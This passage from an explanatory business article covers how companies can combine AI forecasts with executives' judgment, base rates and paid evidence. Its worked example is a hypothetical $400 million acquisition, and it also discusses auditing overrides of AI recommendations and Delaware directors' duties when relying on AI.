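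Buying a competitor is almost impossible to reverse, and much of the result depends on the buyer. BCG Henderson Institute's *The M&A Failure Trap, with Baruch Lev and Feng Gu* estimates that about 45% of success comes from choosing the right target, 20% from the price and 35% from combining the two companies. The AI could still rank a list of possible targets, because the company can easily put a name back on the list.

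### Checking with the AI or handing over the task

Making the AI a critic achieves little if the user asks it to write the plan. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo and colleagues (2026) studied how a tool's design affects this. They asked 976 managers recruited online to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone, estimated its chance of success and then revised it.

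For the revision, the researchers randomly assigned managers to use no AI, ordinary GPT-4o, or a specialized system built on GPT-4o. The specialized system sent each request either to a "brainstormer", which wrote explanations of how a venture could create value, or to a "coach", which gave guidance. Both AI groups saw the same chat window. Two experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much more each AI group's figures rose than the no-AI group's. Asterisks mark differences that chance alone would rarely produce (p < 0.05).

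| | GPT-4o | Specialized system |
|---|---|---|
| All managers: own estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points* |
| All managers: quality of plan | +0.26* | −0.03 |
| Ten or more years of management experience: own estimate | +0.8 points | +4.0 points |
| Ten or more years of management experience: quality | +0.20 | +0.42* |
| PhD holders: own estimate | +4.7 points* | +8.4 points* |
| PhD holders: quality | +0.55 | +0.16 |

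The specialized system made managers more optimistic without improving the average plan. Experienced managers did write better plans with it, and they more often asked it to evaluate or refine their work. PhD holders gained the most confidence but showed no clear improvement. Of the PhD holders using the specialized system, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those using GPT-4o. Among all users who sent a single message, 39% handed over the whole task and 22% asked for evaluation or refinement.

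The experienced managers' confidence rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, although the paper's abstract describes their gains as coming without inflated confidence. Their better plans may have justified some of that increase. The experiment included only 184 experienced managers and 113 PhD holders, and participants chose how to use the AI, so it doesn't prove that checking caused the better plans. It also dates from December 2024, and newer models might produce different results.

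Still, a company can make it easier for users to have the AI check their plans than to hand the planning over to it. Its tool could require users to enter their own plan first, then offer to find the weakest assumption rather than to write a new version. The company should also test whether the AI objects to bad assumptions, for example by inserting a false one, such as a market twice its real size. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that a model's usefulness to managers depends on its ability to question flawed premises.

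### A $400 million acquisition

Suppose a pump manufacturer can buy a smaller competitor for $400 million. The competitor earns $32 million a year in operating profit. The manufacturer's plan would add $20 million a year to that: $12 million from lower costs, mainly by moving production into one plant, and $8 million from selling each company's pumps to the other's customers.

The finance director defines success as an operating profit of at least $40 million from the acquired business in the third year, including these gains. She estimates that the business would be worth $550 million to the manufacturer if the purchase succeeds and $300 million if it fails. The manufacturer would therefore gain $150 million or lose $100 million.

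Six executives write down the chance of success before seeing any AI forecast. The chief executive gives 60%, the head of operations gives 20%, and the others give 50%, 45%, 35% and 30%. Their average is 40%. The AI's forecast, based on the plan and the competitor's accounts, is 65%.

An analyst who has seen none of these forecasts looks up how often acquisitions succeed. The answer depends heavily on the source:

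- Lev and Gu (2024), in *We analyzed 40,000 M&A deals over 40 years. Here’s why 70-75% fail*, imply a success rate of 25% to 30%. According to the CFA Institute (2024), they judge deals by later sales, profit margins and share performance, and by whether the buyer had to write down what it had paid.
- KPMG, which advises companies on acquisitions, puts the success rate at about 43%.
- Sykes, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *M&A Is Not a Coin Flip*, studied nearly 1,300 large deals for the consultancy BCG. The median deal neither created nor destroyed value for the buyer's shareholders over about two years, so roughly half did better than that.

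*Failure and Success in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Renneboog and Vansteenkiste, 2019) explains why such figures are hard to estimate precisely. To judge a deal by the buyer's share price, researchers must estimate what the shares would have returned without the deal, and over three years that estimate can range from 30% to 65% depending on the method. One study reviewed in the paper partly avoids this problem by comparing the winners and losers of close bidding contests, and it found that the losers' shares did 24% better.

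Lev and Gu found that acquisitions of large, unrelated or weak targets do worse. This competitor is small, profitable and in the same industry, so the analyst chooses 35%, above Lev and Gu's average. A company that makes many acquisitions could replace this adjustment with a statistical model. *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen, 2020) found that a simple model using facts known at the announcement predicts a deal's outcome reasonably well, while the stock market's first reaction doesn't.

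Finally, the analyst consults a model from another supplier. It sees only public material, such as the competitor's published accounts, trade journals and reports on similar acquisitions, and not the manufacturer's plan. It gives 40%.

| Source | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Six executives, averaged | 40% |
| First AI, with the internal plan | 65% |
| Second AI, with public documents | 40% |
| Base rate, adjusted for this kind of deal | 35% |
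| **Average of the four** | **45%** |

The executives count as one source because they all saw the same presentations. Counting all nine figures equally would give 42%. Equal weights work well only if the sources are about equally accurate and their errors differ enough, but the manufacturer has no record that would justify other weights.

### When the disagreement matters

If p is the probability of success, the expected value of the purchase in millions of dollars is:

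150p − 100(1 − p) = 250p − 100

The expected value is zero when p is 40%, and each percentage point above or below that changes it by $2.5 million.

| Chance of success | Who gave it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Head of operations | −$50 million |
| 35% | Base rate | −$12.5 million |
| 40% | Executives' average; second AI | 0 |
| 45% | Average of the four sources | +$12.5 million |
| 65% | First AI | +$62.5 million |

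A dispute over whether the chance is 50% or 65% would not change the decision, because buying is worthwhile either way, but a dispute over whether it is 35% or 45% would matter, because the break-even probability is 40% at a price of $400 million. Paying $380 million would lower the break-even probability to 32%, so the manufacturer might gain more from a week of bargaining than from a week of refining its forecast. It also has to ask whether it could survive a $100 million loss, which the expected-value calculation leaves out.

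The analyst compares the assumptions behind the forecasts to find out why they differ. The first AI counted the plan's full $20 million of gains. The head of operations has visited the competitor's plant and doubts that the manufacturer can move production in the planned 18 months. McCarthy reports in *Acquisition with a mission* that buyers achieve about 60% of their projected cost savings but only 7% of their projected gains from growth. At those rates, the plan would add about $7.8 million (0.6 × $12 million + 0.07 × $8 million), bringing profit to $39.8 million, just short of the target. Most of the remaining disagreement is therefore about the plant.

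### Buying evidence

An engineering firm offers to study the plant for $1 million and report in four weeks. Suppose that such studies are favorable for 80% of the deals that would succeed and 30% of those that would fail. Starting from a 45% chance of success:

- The report is favorable with probability 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 52.5%, and the chance of success rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.525 = 69%.
- It is unfavorable with probability 47.5%, and the chance of success falls to 0.09 ÷ 0.475 = 19%.

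If the manufacturer buys only after a favorable report, its expected gain is 0.36 × $150 million − 0.165 × $100 million = $37.5 million. Without the study it is $12.5 million, so the study is worth up to $25 million. A vaguer study, favorable for 60% of the successes and 50% of the failures, would be worth only $0.5 million, less than its price.

The engineers conclude that moving production would take four years. When the analyst gives their report to the first AI, it cuts its forecast from 65% to 30%. The calculation above gives a 19% chance. Both figures are below 40%, so the directors decide not to pay $400 million. At 19%, the competitor is worth slightly less than $350 million to them. They offer $340 million and the seller refuses.

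The manufacturer can no longer score the forecasts of success, but it can score forecasts of events that don't depend on the purchase, such as whether the competitor's profit exceeds $32 million next year or another company buys it within twelve months. The analyst saves these forecasts with the original ones, the definition of success, the documents each AI read and the reasons people changed their minds. If the purchase had gone ahead, these forecasts would also have covered whether production moved on time and whether the competitor's ten largest customers stayed for a year.

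### When to simply follow the AI

Someone who trusts the AI could object that the manufacturer persuaded itself to give up a good deal. If purchases that this AI gives a 65% chance of success do succeed 65% of the time, blocking one costs $62.5 million on average. If there was a 10% chance that a rival would buy the competitor during the study, waiting also cost $3.75 million of the expected $37.5 million.

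Adding the executives' opinions could also have made the forecast worse, which is the augmentation trap. The extra steps helped here because they uncovered a fact about the plant that the AI didn't have. A company can usually skip a step if no likely answer would change the decision, or if the step wouldn't bring in information the AI lacks.

An organization should follow the AI when the AI's role is to decide or to make the default recommendation, its forecasts on similar decisions have scored better than both the staff's and a simple rule's, and nobody can name an important fact it lacked. In that case, the organization shouldn't abandon the AI after the first bad result.

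People find this difficult. Camuffo and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and others in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing small mistakes, but were much more willing to use them if they could adjust the results slightly. Letting staff make small overrides may therefore be worthwhile even if the overrides don't help, because staff may otherwise stop using the AI.

### Auditing overrides

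A company can't tell whether overrides help by comparing overridden recommendations with accepted ones, because people tend to override in unusual cases. For small, frequent decisions, it can run an experiment. Suppose the online shop's staff ask to change 200 of the AI's prices. The shop makes a random half of the changes, keeps the AI's price for the rest, and compares the average weekly profit per item:

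| Reason staff gave | Override took effect | AI's price stayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the AI lacked, such as a local festival | $1,120 | $1,000 | +$120 |
| General judgment | $950 | $1,010 | −$60 |

Each average covers 50 items. If profits typically vary by $200 from item to item, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about $40 (200 × √(2 ÷ 50)). The first difference is three times that, so overrides based on new facts almost certainly help. The second could still be due to chance, so the shop should collect more results before banning such overrides.

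A company won't decide a $400 million acquisition by coin toss, but it can ask anyone who overrides the AI to make a forecast that differs from the AI's and will resolve within a year. Suppose a sales director rejects a plan because she thinks a major customer has only a 40% chance of renewing its contract, while the AI's forecast is 80%. If the customer renews, her squared error is 0.36 and the AI's is 0.04. One result proves little, but after fifty the company will have some idea whose disagreements with the AI deserve more weight.

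The direction of the overrides can reveal a problem sooner. Suppose 18 of a chief executive's last 20 overrides favored a larger deal. If overrides were equally likely to favor larger and smaller deals, 18 or more would favor larger ones about once in 5,000 times. There may be a good reason, such as an AI that consistently undervalues acquisitions, but the audit committee should ask what it is.

The company should also review a random sample of the recommendations that people accepted, because auditing only the overrides would miss mistakes nobody questioned. Camuffo and colleagues advise tracking how often people revise decisions and how they spend their time, because self-reports of AI use are unreliable. If a board has approved thirty AI-drafted plans without changing any, the drafts may be excellent or the directors may not be reading them. Recording how long the directors had each draft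 open would help the company tell which explanation is right.

### Who answers for the decision

The board is responsible for the acquisition decision, whichever AI it consulted. If the pump manufacturer is incorporated in Delaware, like most large US companies, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the company under the direction of its board and requires every director to be "a natural person". A Delaware company therefore couldn't give an AI a board seat like SKAI's.

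Delaware courts rarely second-guess business decisions, even ones that turn out badly. According to the State of Delaware, this protection, called the business judgment rule, applies if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and they decide with due care and in good faith. Due care requires them to inform themselves before deciding.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 1985, is the best-known case of directors who failed to do so. In September 1980, the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it for $55 a share, or about $690 million, after a two-hour meeting. They had no documents and relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who had not read the merger agreement.

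The price looked generous because the shares were trading at about $38. But Van Gorkom had chosen it by considering whether a buyer could finance the purchase with borrowed money, not by working out what the company was worth. The finance chief had made similar calculations and could have explained how they differed from a valuation, but no director asked about them. The court found the directors grossly negligent, although nobody had accused them of dishonesty.

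A board that accepts an AI's 65% estimate without asking about the assumptions behind it could make much the same mistake. The court did not require an outside valuation, though, and it judged the decision to sell by the information reasonably available at the time. The pump manufacturer's directors need to ask where the AI's figure comes from, but they don't need a dozen models or a correct forecast.

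Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from an outside "person" the company chose with reasonable care for their expertise. An AI may not count as a person. JD Supra raises a similar question about California, whose law lists the people directors may rely on. The finance director can give the board a firmer basis for relying on the AI's analysis by checking it and presenting it as her own report. Even then, the Delaware court expects "good faith, not blind, reliance".

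An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that directors may get little protection if they leave oversight entirely to an AI system and never review whether that is reasonable. The author expects courts to examine whether directors tried to understand the system's role and arranged for validation and regular reviews, rather than judge the algorithm itself. This prediction remains largely untested. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risks.

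Directors could eventually face the opposite complaint. An interviewee in Governance Intelligence suggests that shareholders of a struggling company might sue its board for not using AI. The pump manufacturer's records would help its directors answer either complaint, because the records show that the board consulted two AI models, questioned their assumptions and paid for evidence on the point that mattered most.
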